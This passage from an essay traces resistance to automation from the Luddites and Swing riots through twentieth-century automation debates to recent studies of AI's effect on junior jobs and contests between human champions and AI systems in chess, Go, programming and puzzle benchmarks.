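Historians largely agree about what happened but disagree about why. Hobsbawm called much machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". In this view workers destroyed whatever would hurt an employer most, such as a loom, a haystack or a load of finished cloth, because scattered, poorly paid people without strike funds had few other ways to stop production. The best evidence comes from Nottinghamshire, where the town clerk explained in 1814 that knitters could strike against one firm because most of its men owned their frames. Most firms rented frames to their workers, which gave them control over the workers, and the clerk thought breaking the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce those firms. The hosiers offered the old prices after the attacks of March 1811, which suggests he was right.

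E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), gave more weight to the loss of legal protection, and described Luddism as a "crisis point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation". The old statutes had been repealed and the petitions had failed before the violence began, which fits his view. Binfield compares the Nottinghamshire knitters, who still had their charter and wrote in mostly moderate, legal language, with the Yorkshire croppers, who had lost their one protective statute and called for the overthrow of the government. Binfield accepts that it would be hard to prove that the charter caused the moderation. Griffin reports research by Matthew Roberts, who found that neither trade unions nor appeals to the law were central in the villages around Nottingham, where most of the attacks took place.

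The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey stresses displacement, the loss of work to machines. Nottinghamshire supports this view least, because knitters there had used frames for generations, although the Duke of Newcastle complained at the time that a new type let employers replace men with women. The shearing frames in Yorkshire support it much better.

Luddism alone cannot settle the dispute, because it coincided with a war that had closed American markets to British cloth and with high food prices after two bad harvests. The Swing riots are more informative, because records survive for thousands of parishes, with and without machines, most of which had no riot.

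### Threshing machines and riots

Before mechanization, threshing provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold. Caprettini and Voth (2020) asked in *Rage against the Machines* whether the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 broke out where these machines had spread.

To locate threshing machines, Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, from January 1800 to July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, some offering a farm for sale or lease along with its machine and others listing a manufacturer's customers. They added the machines recorded in a series of agricultural surveys and compared the result with a record of riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one.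 After adjustment for population density, farm employment and distance from the first riot, among other factors, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

This correlation might understate or overstate the effect of machines on riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide some of the effect, or some unmeasured local trait may have encouraged both machines and riots. The advertisements also missed most machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, something that affects how many machines a parish has but should not otherwise influence riots. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit. British clay holds water and is hard to work, so farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter land. Parishes with heavy soil therefore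 had less use for the machines, regardless of their laborers' mood.

The estimate comes from dividing one difference by another. Compared with a parish that had no heavy soil, a parish made up entirely of it had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots:

0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per recorded machine.

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine has a 95% interval of about 3.2 to 9.5, so the effect is clearly above zero, but its size is hard to believe. Gaps in the advertisements probably account for much of that size. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. If the advertisements recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, each actual machine caused around 0.7 riots. This correction is rough, but even 0.7 is more than twice the average number of riots per parish.

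The method fails if heavy soil made people less likely to riot for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth found that heavy soil was unrelated to population density, the share of farm workers, spending on poor relief, or unrest before 1830. The check on earlier unrest is the weakest, because their search found only 679 incidents in the previous seven decades. Some connection between machines and riots is also automatic, because people could only break machines where there were machines. But rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, while the whole wave included more than 3,000 incidents, many of them arson or attacks on officials.

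Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by their distance from 15 manufacturing centers. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, presumably because many laborers there could leave for jobs in the towns. The link was markedly stronger where landowners had enclosed more land. Enclosure converted common land into private farms, which took away the grazing that laborers had used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Soil is too weak an instrument within these smaller groups to show causation, so both findings are correlations, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

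The study is good evidence that displacement explains where people rioted, but weaker evidence about why they rioted in 1830. Griffin points out that a farm in West Sussex had installed a threshing machine nearly 40 years before the attacks there. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium better explain the timing. Many crowds also demanded higher wages, more poor relief or lower church tithes.

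The courts heard 1,976 Swing cases, and 19 people were executed and 505 transported. Some magistrates had advised farmers to stop using threshing machines, but Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, reminded them that the law protected the machines like any other property. Even so, fear of arson kept farmers in many districts from returning to general use of the machines until about 1840. The laborers thus won a limit on machinery that Parliament never enacted and the Luddites' petitions never secured, although the wage increases soon disappeared.

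### How the name became an insult

Opponents of the Luddites defended machinery while the attacks were still going on. In a Manchester handbill of March 1812, a writer signing as "An Old Weaver" argued that cheaper thread increased the demand for weaving and that machines had already quadrupled the number of spinners and weavers. The writer compared the rioters to ferrymen who had rioted over a new bridge across the Thames. Economists later used similar reasoning to describe the "Luddite fallacy", the supposed mistake of thinking that labor-saving machines cause lasting unemployment. The writer conceded that "here and there one man has less employment", but held that the few had no right to complain when nearly everyone gained.

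Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) traces the caricature of the backward Luddite to the prosecutors at the trials, while Randall considers it mainly a product of Victorian pride in industry. Scholars helped to keep it alive, and in 1952 Hobsbawm was still disputing a recent history that dismissed the movement as a "pointless, frenzied" uprising. The word's meaning later shifted from hostility to technology toward incompetence with it. By 2011, Smithsonian magazine was quoting a woman, locked out of her house, who called her husband a "stupid Luddite" for leaving his phone off. Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* notes that skeptics of technology now jokingly call themselves Luddites.

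Merchant calls himself a Luddite in earnest, arguing that the Luddites did not oppose technology but resisted its use to destroy their livelihoods. He extends the name to illustrators who want news outlets to give up AI-generated images and to the screenwriters who went on strike in 2023. The Nottinghamshire evidence supports him well. Binfield told Smithsonian magazine that the Luddites "were totally fine with machines" provided that trained, decently paid workers used them to make good products. That description is too generous to the movement as a whole. The croppers wanted the shearing frames gone, and a Stockport manufacturer received a letter threatening to destroy steam looms, whoever owned them.

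Each meaning of "Luddite" affects people who want rules differently. Suppose illustrators ask for a law requiring AI companies to get their consent before training models on their drawings. An opponent who calls them Luddites changes the subject from consent to whether AI should exist at all, much as Liverpool answered a bill about stockings with a defense of machinery. If the illustrators joke that they are Luddites, they make their objection sound like a personal failing or a matter of taste, neither of which calls for a law. Merchant's meaning returns attention to the company's conduct and makes the demand for consent look ordinary, like the knitters' demands for fair prices and trained workers.

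His meaning also has drawbacks. Many people know only the insult, and those who know the history will also remember the machine-breaking and the murder of Horsfall, so the label may lose a campaign some support. The label also suits some kinds of regulation better than others. The knitters wanted a say in how employers used a familiar machine, which is close to what workers want in disputes over pay or consent. Their example is much less useful to people whose main fear is that an AI system will escape its owner's control.

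## Automation scares of the twentieth century and the stories that calmed them

Twentieth-century Americans who wanted limits on machines faced the same accusation as the Luddites, that they were against progress. The accusation came up in two long public debates, over technological unemployment in the 1930s and over automation in the 1950s and 1960s.

### The 1930s: work for the surplus

Worry about automation began before the Depression. The New Republic's *Victims of the Machine* (1927) opened with an electrical company's "mechanical man" that could answer a telephone, and expected readers to think of Frankenstein or the robots in the play *R.U.R.* Four months later, a New York Times headline announced that the "march of the machine" was making idle hands. Unemployment was only 4.2% at the time, according to History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*.

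Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, introduced many readers to the term "technological unemployment" and called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold in a hundred years, and that people might share the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks. British and American income per person is now roughly five times its 1930 level, consistent with his forecast, but the fifteen-hour week never came. Keynes deliberately set the near future aside and did not offer what laid-off workers most needed, an estimate of how long the "temporary" phase would last.

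In Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times* (1936), machinery swallows a factory worker and spits him out, which became the most famous image of the fear of automation. An Issues in Science and Technology essay on stories about work reads the film as a tale in which technology is destiny. Chaplin himself was less fatalistic. According to BYU's account of the film, he told a newspaper in 1931 that machinery should benefit mankind, and he drew up a plan for sharing wealth and work more evenly. In the film, the boss orders the assembly line to run faster, so a viewer can blame him as easily as the machine.

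Fear of machines contributed to a campaign in Washington for shorter working hours. Senator Hugo Black's bill of December 1932 would have barred from interstate trade any goods made by people working more than five days a week or six hours a day. The American Federation of Labor had drafted it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Thirty-Hour Week*, and Black hoped it would create 6 million jobs. The Senate passed it in April 1933 by 53 votes to 30. Roosevelt thought it too rigid, and it stalled in the House, but Kidd's *Black Thirty-Hour Bill* credits it with pushing the administration to write a broader measure, the National Industrial Recovery Act. Employers who joined the recovery program agreed to a 35-hour limit. They soon ignored it, but the American Economic Association reports that a 40-hour week became the norm and then entered federal law in 1938. Displacement was only one motive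 for the campaign, and Kidd says that supporters mainly saw the shorter week as a short-term way to relieve the Depression.

A proposal to tax labor-saving machines had more popular support but much less success. Woirol's *The Machine Taxers* (2018) traces it from conversations among friends and letters to local newspapers up to federal policy proposals. Professional economists gave it no support, and its backers offered few details of how the tax would work and faced constant accusations of hostility to progress. An article by the tax historian Joseph Thorndike, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Thorndike* (2026), calls the idea the forgotten ancestor of today's proposals to tax AI.

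Industry answered the fear with publicity. Bix (2000), in *Inventing ourselves out of jobs?*, the main history of the debate, devotes a chapter to business's defense of the machine and describes a campaign of advertising, speeches and World's Fair exhibits. Roosevelt (1940), in *Annual Message to the Congress*, admitted that the country had not yet found work for the surplus labor that industrial efficiency had created. He spoke of "finding jobs faster than invention can take them away", and his answer was a larger national income. War production soon raised national income, and the issue largely disappeared after 1940.

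### The 1950s and 1960s: automation

The second scare began with computers. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that an automatic machine was the equivalent of slave labor, and that anyone who competed with it would have to accept a slave's terms. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. A history of the episode in The American Interest observes that writers worried about what people would do with their leisure in good years, and about mass unemployment in slumps. Mokyr (2022), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, likewise finds that such fears have often appeared when growth was slowing.

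Union leaders were calmer than the intellectuals. Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, considered automation more a blessing than a curse because it would remove the dirtiest jobs. He bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would have reduced what companies saved by replacing workers with machines. In 1955 Ford agreed to a smaller measure, a company fund that topped up the state unemployment benefits of laid-off workers.

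In October 1960, Harry Bridges's West Coast longshoremen's union sold its work rules to shipping companies in the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. The companies could bring in machinery and cut the size of work gangs, and in return they paid about $5 million a year for five and a half years. The money gave older men $7,920 to retire and guaranteed registered longshoremen a minimum income if machines reduced their work. Cargo grew so fast, partly because of the Vietnam War, that the men never needed the guarantee. The agreement left out casual workers and the men on the union's lower "B" list. It was a good bargain for the members who voted on it, but some of the burden fell on people who would otherwise have joined the trade later.

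The federal government paid for retraining. Conversable Economist (2014) quotes an early-1960s plan to spend four years teaching new skills to workers in areas of chronic unemployment.

#### The Triple Revolution

Some people thought this was hopelessly inadequate. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Johnson a memorandum about weapons, civil rights and, above all, "cybernation", the committee's word for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. The memorandum's signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the Detroit auto worker James Boggs.

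The committee based its argument on growth in output per hour of more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average, and on unemployment that had stayed at or above 5.5%. It reasoned that machines were now producing goods without generating the wages people needed to buy them. It asked the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a matter of right. For the transition it wanted more teachers, public works, a tax on excess profits and the use of government licensing to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation. The licensing proposal fits poorly with the rest, since the memorandum also rejected calls to slow technology down and wanted a planned expansion of it. The public works were also small compared with the revolution the committee described. By its own ratio, the $2 billion a year it suggested would have created 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, when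 4 million people were officially unemployed.

The White House replied politely two weeks later that the president had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change, so the memorandum did not produce the commission. Modern Age counted more than 500 newspapers and magazines that discussed the memorandum within about a year. An editorial in Life (1964) called the income guarantee a leap into socialism and doubted that it would be a voting issue that year.

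#### The commission's answer

The president signed the law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. The commission wrote "We dissent from this view" about the claim that the economy was on the verge of transformation. According to The American Interest, it reasoned that the jump in productivity was less significant than it had looked and had causes besides technology, and that 16 of the 36 largest industries were unlikely to see any automation in the next decade.

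The commission blamed unemployment mostly on weak demand, and events supported this view. After the 1964 tax cuts, unemployment fell from 5.4% to about 4%, even as machines continued to spread. If machines had been the main cause, the tax cuts should not have helped so much. Military spending on Vietnam also helped, again by raising demand.

The commission's members thought displacement was real. In his introduction to the report, the chairman recalled that employment in coal mining fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, and that factories had 700,000 fewer production jobs than at the end of the Korean War. The commission rejected the memorandum's diagnosis but proposed a version of its main remedy, recommending that the government act as employer of last resort and put a floor under family incomes. Jobs were plentiful, so there was little hurry. Congress never enacted a general income floor,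 though the House passed President Nixon's version in 1970. According to The American Interest, automation began to take a heavy toll on American industry after the recession of 1973–74, by which time hardly anyone was debating it.

#### The 8 percent

In 1965, a year after the memorandum and the articles about it, the pollster Louis Harris asked Americans whether they felt threatened by automation at work. Only 8% said yes, and more than three in four said it would make no difference, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*.

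The committee and Harris addressed different things, so the poll is only weak evidence that a story can fill the press and leave most of the public unmoved. The committee was forecasting the whole economy over decades, while Harris asked people about their own work in a year of falling unemployment. Somebody could agree with the whole memorandum and still feel safe in their own job. In an economy of 69 million jobs, 8% of job holders would still be about 5.5 million people, more than the number then officially unemployed. Marist Poll compares the 8% with recent answers about AI and jobs in general and concludes that opinion has shifted. It may have, but answers to two such different questions are not enough to establish that.

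### Four stock stories

#### Robots that don't buy cars

In the popular version, Henry Ford II shows Reuther around an automated plant and asks how he will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars.

Reuther did tell a story like this in the mid-1950s, about a visit to Ford's engine plant in Cleveland, where linked machine tools passed engine parts along automatically. In his telling, an unnamed company manager made the joke about union dues. Later storytellers replaced the manager with Henry Ford II. They must have added the robots too, because the first industrial robot began operating in 1961, at a General Motors plant in New Jersey.

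The story's point is that mass production needs customers with wages, and the Triple Revolution committee made the same argument at greater length. The argument is weaker for one company than it sounds. Suppose an automaker has 150,000 workers, each of whom buys one of its cars every four years. That is 37,500 cars a year, under 2% of sales for a company selling 2 million, and no automaker would keep workers on to protect those sales. Automation threatens demand only if employers everywhere cut their wage bills at once and nobody else spends the money they save. A government can respond to that with tax cuts or spending, as the US government did in 1964. The story also wrongly makes Reuther look like an opponent of the machines.

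#### The bank tellers who kept their jobs

Economists often cite the cash machine to calm fears about automation. American banks began installing the machines around 1970, yet the number of tellers in the country rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. The economist James Bessen, who did most to make the example famous, explained that the machines let banks run each branch with fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them.

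All of that is true. But tellers per urban branch fell by about 35% between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by about 43%:

0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93.

By those figures, the extra branches did not quite make up for the smaller staffs. Looser banking laws also encouraged the new branches, so the machines were not the only cause. Total employment in the US grew by about 40% between 1980 and 2010, so tellers were a shrinking share of it even in the good years for teller jobs.

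Customers then moved to banking by phone, banks closed branches, and by 2023 there were about 350,000 tellers, more than a third fewer than in 2010. The cash machine had taken over one of the teller's tasks, while the phone removed much of the reason to visit a branch. Accounts of cash machines and tellers that end in 2010 leave out this decline.

#### Workers and horses

The gloomiest of the four is from Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics for tracing how industries supply one another. In 1983 he wrote that the role of humans in production would diminish just as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses.

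The US had around 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Accounts of this decline usually leave out the previous century, when the number of horses rose severalfold as railroads and steam spread, because freight had to be hauled to and from stations. An observer in 1900 could have told an optimistic story about horses much like the one about bank tellers. A long record of machines raising demand for a kind of labor is therefore poor evidence that the next machine will.

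Unlike horses, workers can learn a new trade, vote and own shares in the companies that make the machines replacing them, although most own few shares and a displaced 58-year-old may gain little from a new trade. Leontief's comparison is therefore a reasonable warning about wages, but it is little help in predicting what a democracy would do if wages collapsed.

#### The "Luddite fallacy"

The label "Luddite fallacy" can quickly end an argument about automation. It implies that anyone who fears lasting job losses must believe there is a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. The reassurance dates back at least to 1930, when the economist Paul Douglas, later a senator, wrote that better machinery does not throw workers "permanently out of employment". *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future* (2018), from ITIF, a think tank that favors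 innovation, quotes him.

Total employment has recovered after every earlier wave of machinery, which is strong evidence against the idea that there is a fixed amount of work. But this long-run recovery doesn't show what will happen over the next ten years or in a particular trade. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first thought that machines benefited everyone, but in 1821 he accepted that they could harm the working class. British real wages grew slowly, if at all, for several decades of the Industrial Revolution, while output per worker rose.

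Economists do not reject the idea of technological unemployment as firmly as the label "fallacy" implies. *What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) reviews all 153 articles that used the term in twelve leading economics journals and finds "a surprising consensus" that technological change may cause unemployment. Textbooks mostly leave the subject out, which may be why the fallacy sounds settled to people who have taken only one economics course.

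They also found that definitions were usually brief and imprecise. Suppose software displaces 100,000 bookkeepers, who all find other work within three years, many at lower pay. An economist who looks at the national unemployment rate sees no effect, while one who looks at bookkeepers sees a clear case of technological unemployment. Both are right about the data. MIT economist David Autor makes a related point in an interview discussed in Angry Bear's *What is the Most Useful Idea in Economics?*, saying that work will not run out, but some people will end up in worse jobs than they had.

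### AI and the newest workers

If the reassuring stories apply to AI, total employment should hold up and most losses should be local. The most discussed evidence against complacency is an August 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, based on monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age. From late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to July 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6% to 9%.

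Companies that employ many programmers may have had a bad few years, so the researchers also compared workers inside the same firm in the same month, which cancels out anything that hit the whole company. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs still fell 13% relative to those in the least exposed ones, while pay barely changed. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to do tasks outright, and young people's employment held up where AI was used mainly to assist workers. A Harvard study by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, using résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms, found a similar fall in junior jobs at firms that adopted AI, mostly from slower hiring rather than layoffs.

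Skeptics have a good point about timing. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, and hiring in some jobs exposed to AI weakened before ChatGPT was released. The Stanford team found the same pattern when it reran its analysis without technology firms and without computer occupations. That weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because a company that is unsure about the economy may cut junior office hiring first for reasons unrelated to AI.

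Other data show much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found essentially no effect on either through 2024, and could rule out average changes of more than a percent or two. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it did when earlier technologies such as the internet arrived.

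I think these results conflict less than the headlines did. An average over all workers can stay flat while beginners do worse, since beginners are a small part of the workforce in any one year. Denmark may also differ from the US. The bigger weakness is that all of these data end in 2025 or earlier. AI systems have since learned to carry out far longer tasks without help, so the flat results are weak evidence about 2026.

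The Stanford pattern most resembles what happened on the docks, where the men already on the register did fine. The stock stories are mostly about people who might lose a job they have. Someone who was never hired is not shown around a plant, collects no retirement payment, and is not counted in layoffs.

Those counts are unreliable because employers choose the explanation. Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in late 2025, and early reports tied them to AI. The company then said the reason was "culture", an explanation that Jacobin's *The Robots Are on the March, Handing Out Pink Slips* (2025) rejected. A company can gain from blaming AI if that appeals to investors, or from denying AI's role if customers or staff would object, so either explanation is weak evidence without the payroll records.

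Some labor writers think the number of jobs is the wrong thing to watch. Resnikoff, in *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, argues that employers have long used machines, or even just talk of machines, to turn good jobs into bad ones. Brian Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, makes a similar case in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026). He sees bosses using AI as leverage to deskill people. We can't tell from interviews how common this is, and workers with a grievance are more likely to talk to him. But a translator who now corrects machine output for half the old rate still counts as employed, so the change wouldn't show up in employment figures.

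The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson have proposed a different test, under which a technology is pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable (Conversable Economist, *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?*, 2026). The cash machine met that test passably for about thirty years, but the banking app did not.

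## Public contests between people and AI

A staged contest between a person and a machine produces a winner within days, whereas payroll records take years to show how a machine affects a trade. Three such contests drew unusual attention: Garry Kasparov's chess match against IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, Lee Sedol's match at the board game Go against AlphaGo in 2016, and a 2025 programming final in which Przemysław Dębiak beat a model from OpenAI. As in the legend of John Henry, who beat the steam drill, one champion stood for everybody else, but Kasparov and Lee lost.

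### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996 and played an improved version over six games in New York in May 1997. He won the first game and lost the second, and the next three were draws. Deep Blue won the sixth game and took the match 3½ to 2½, with each draw counting as half a point. The press had treated the match as more momentous than a one-game margin suggests, and Newsweek's cover called it "The Brain's Last Stand".

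Kasparov's own comments encouraged that reading. In *Chasm of comprehension*, Wei quotes his account of an earlier game in which a pawn sacrifice made him feel he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table. In the rematch, a move in the second game baffled him, and after the fifth game he felt the match was already over. "When I see something that is well beyond my understanding, I'm afraid," he said.

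Digital Trends later described the unsettling move as a fail-safe that the program used because it could not find a useful play. Wei notes that people still argue over whether the move was a mistake. If it was, the champion mistook a glitch for insight, and spectators who saw only the moves probably could not have told the difference. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine, so nobody found out whether Deep Blue could win again.

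### Lee Sedol and the "AlphaGo shock"

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. The game has far too many possible positions for the kind of search that worked in chess, and many experts thought a computer was about ten years from beating a top professional. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, learned from records of human games and then by playing against itself.

Lee, one of the best Go players in history, expected to win easily. AlphaGo won the first three games in Seoul, Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth. Digital Trends likened Lee's surprising play to Deep Blue's odd move, since each confounded a favored opponent. The comparison is limited because Kasparov lost his nerve, which a program cannot do.

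Founding Fuel's *AlphaGo vs. Lee Se-dol* (2016) presented the match as a repeat of Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, with another technology giant behind the machine. Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to portray AlphaGo as harmless. The mood in South Korea was dark. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* recalled a headline about the "Horrifying Evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent's remark that many people had spent the evening drinking.

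For *Us vs. Them* (2017), Changhoon Oh and colleagues interviewed 22 people about the AlphaGo match. Participants tacitly spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", comparable to a human being, and feared that it would become a threat to human existence. Oh and colleagues concluded that people's relationship with AI was confrontational.

Twenty-two interviews can show how people talk about a subject but are too few to estimate how many people talk that way. The format of the match may also have led participants to describe a confrontation, since Lee sat opposite a man who placed a computer's moves on the board, and the score was listed under two names. The same participants might have used friendlier language about the voice assistants on their phones.

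*AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) reported a British Science Association survey in which 60% feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% that it would destroy humanity. The results came out in the same week as AlphaGo's win, but without an earlier survey of the same people, they cannot show that the match frightened anyone. Conn also mentioned news reports that many South Koreans now feared AI more, which is plausible, but such reports are not a measurement of public opinion.

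#### The trillion-won plan

Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo ended on March 15, 2016. Two days later, South Korean President Park Geun-hye spoke about AI and announced a council to overhaul the country's research system. The government would spend 1 trillion won, about $840 million, on AI research over five years, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. Much of the plan centered on a new institute near Seoul that several private companies were setting up. The state would pay for core research projects once the institute was established.

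President Park called South Korea "ironically lucky" that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late, according to a Nature passage reproduced in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the NZ Herald that the government had given AI little attention before the match, and that investing in it then became a popular catchphrase.

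Some of the plan probably existed before the match, since officials would struggle to design a five-year program and persuade several companies to found an institute in two days. Tying it to an event that the whole country had just watched made it easier to promote, and a parliamentary election was less than a month away. The match most likely determined when the plan was announced and how it was presented, and it may have increased the funding. Budget drafts from before March 9 would show whether it did, and by how much.

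Even on the strongest reading of its influence, the match led the South Korean government to invest in the technology that had just alarmed the public, not to regulate it. The government was responding to newspapers' worries that the country was falling behind in a growth industry. Some academics complained that the money was going to companies. A story of human defeat can therefore affect policy quickly without producing the limits on machines that some people want.

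### Ten hours in Tokyo

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo bring together some of the world's best competitive programmers. The heuristic division sets one problem with no known perfect answer, and contestants keep improving their programs to raise their scores. In July 2025 the problem was to steer robots around a 30-by-30 grid (Research in Poland, 2025). Twelve people and one OpenAI model worked on it for ten hours.

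The model led for most of the day, but Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked for OpenAI, overtook it and finished 9.5% ahead, with about 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion. He wrote that humanity had prevailed "(for now!)". Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reported that he was "completely exhausted" and answered its headline question with "Yes!". Heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) more carefully called the win narrow but symbolic.

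A headline saying that AI had beaten eleven of the twelve finalists would have been just as accurate. An employer wondering what software can do learns more from those eleven than from the champion, just as a railroad contractor should care more about his average steel driver than his best one. A few months later, an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI beat 804 people in another AtCoder contest, using about $1,300 of computing.

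In 2026 the organizers offered an extra 600,000 yen, the Humanity Prevails Award, to any finalist who beat the AI and came first, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026). They also chose a heuristic problem meant to favor people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reported that OpenAI's system won so easily that Dębiak guessed humans would need at least a few more days to match it. The organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division.

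The other division sets mathematical problems with exact solutions, and OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter it in 2025. This time the system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved. It scored 8,300 points and the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). An OpenAI researcher said the company's systems could not have solved most of those problems six months earlier.

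The older result was still circulating in November 2026, when a South Korean newspaper ran Hong Chae-wan's (2026) piece on Dębiak's victory, *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다* ("The man who used to build AI took on AI and won"). Hong accepted that the rankings may change and argued that the judgment people gain by struggling with problems keeps its value. That may well be true, but a reader who saw only the headline would wrongly conclude that humans still beat AI at competitive programming.

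### What one score leaves out

A contest needs a score that everybody accepts. That requirement favors tasks on which AI improves fastest, because a developer can use the same kind of score to train a model. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, argues that current reasoning models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and an exact signal of whether an answer is right. Programming contests meet both conditions. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describes a system specialized using 22,000 selected problems, a supply of marked examples that few office jobs have. On the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the leading contest for school students, the system scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

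The scores in these contests also don't measure cost or reliability. Dębiak gave up a day and a good deal of sleep to compete for ten hours, but the score did not show what the model's ten hours cost OpenAI. As for reliability, in 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional, by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. A best-of-five match against Lee would probably never have exposed such a flaw, but a business that relied on a system for years might well encounter one.

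How far a machine's victory threatens jobs depends on whether customers want the result or the performance, which the score doesn't measure. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019 and blamed AI, which he said had made it impossible to be the best. But decades after Deep Blue, people still pay to watch humans play chess because they care who is playing. They don't care in the same way about who prepares a spreadsheet.

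### How quickly "humans still win" expires

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games with no instructions. A player sees a colored grid and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying a few actions. The score rewards solving a game in few moves relative to the number people needed, which penalizes trying everything at random. People could solve every game, while the best AI models scored below 1%.

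By September that comparison was out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* put the model at 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The model reached 99.9% on an adapted setup that also preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. In November TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the next version was the first model to reach 100%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) noted that this was the adapted score and that the model got 70.3% on the standard setup.

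Constantin (2026) drew attention to the gap in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A harness is the software around a model. The warning is useful, but the headline goes too far. The standard score alone had risen from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, so the models had plainly improved. It is also reasonable to let a model keep its earlier reasoning, since human players remember their last move. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same kind of change tripled an older model's low score. The setup therefore matters a great deal, but a high score also requires a capable model.

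On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $26,000, while a run at medium effort cost about $48,000 and scored only 38.6%. The higher-effort run cost less because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

Tests of ordinary work give a different picture of the same models. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic published scores for it in November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That month, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which graded models by hand on tasks from Epoch's own research.

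| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted | Freelance projects | Epoch AI's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | about 21% | no figure |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | no figure | 65% |
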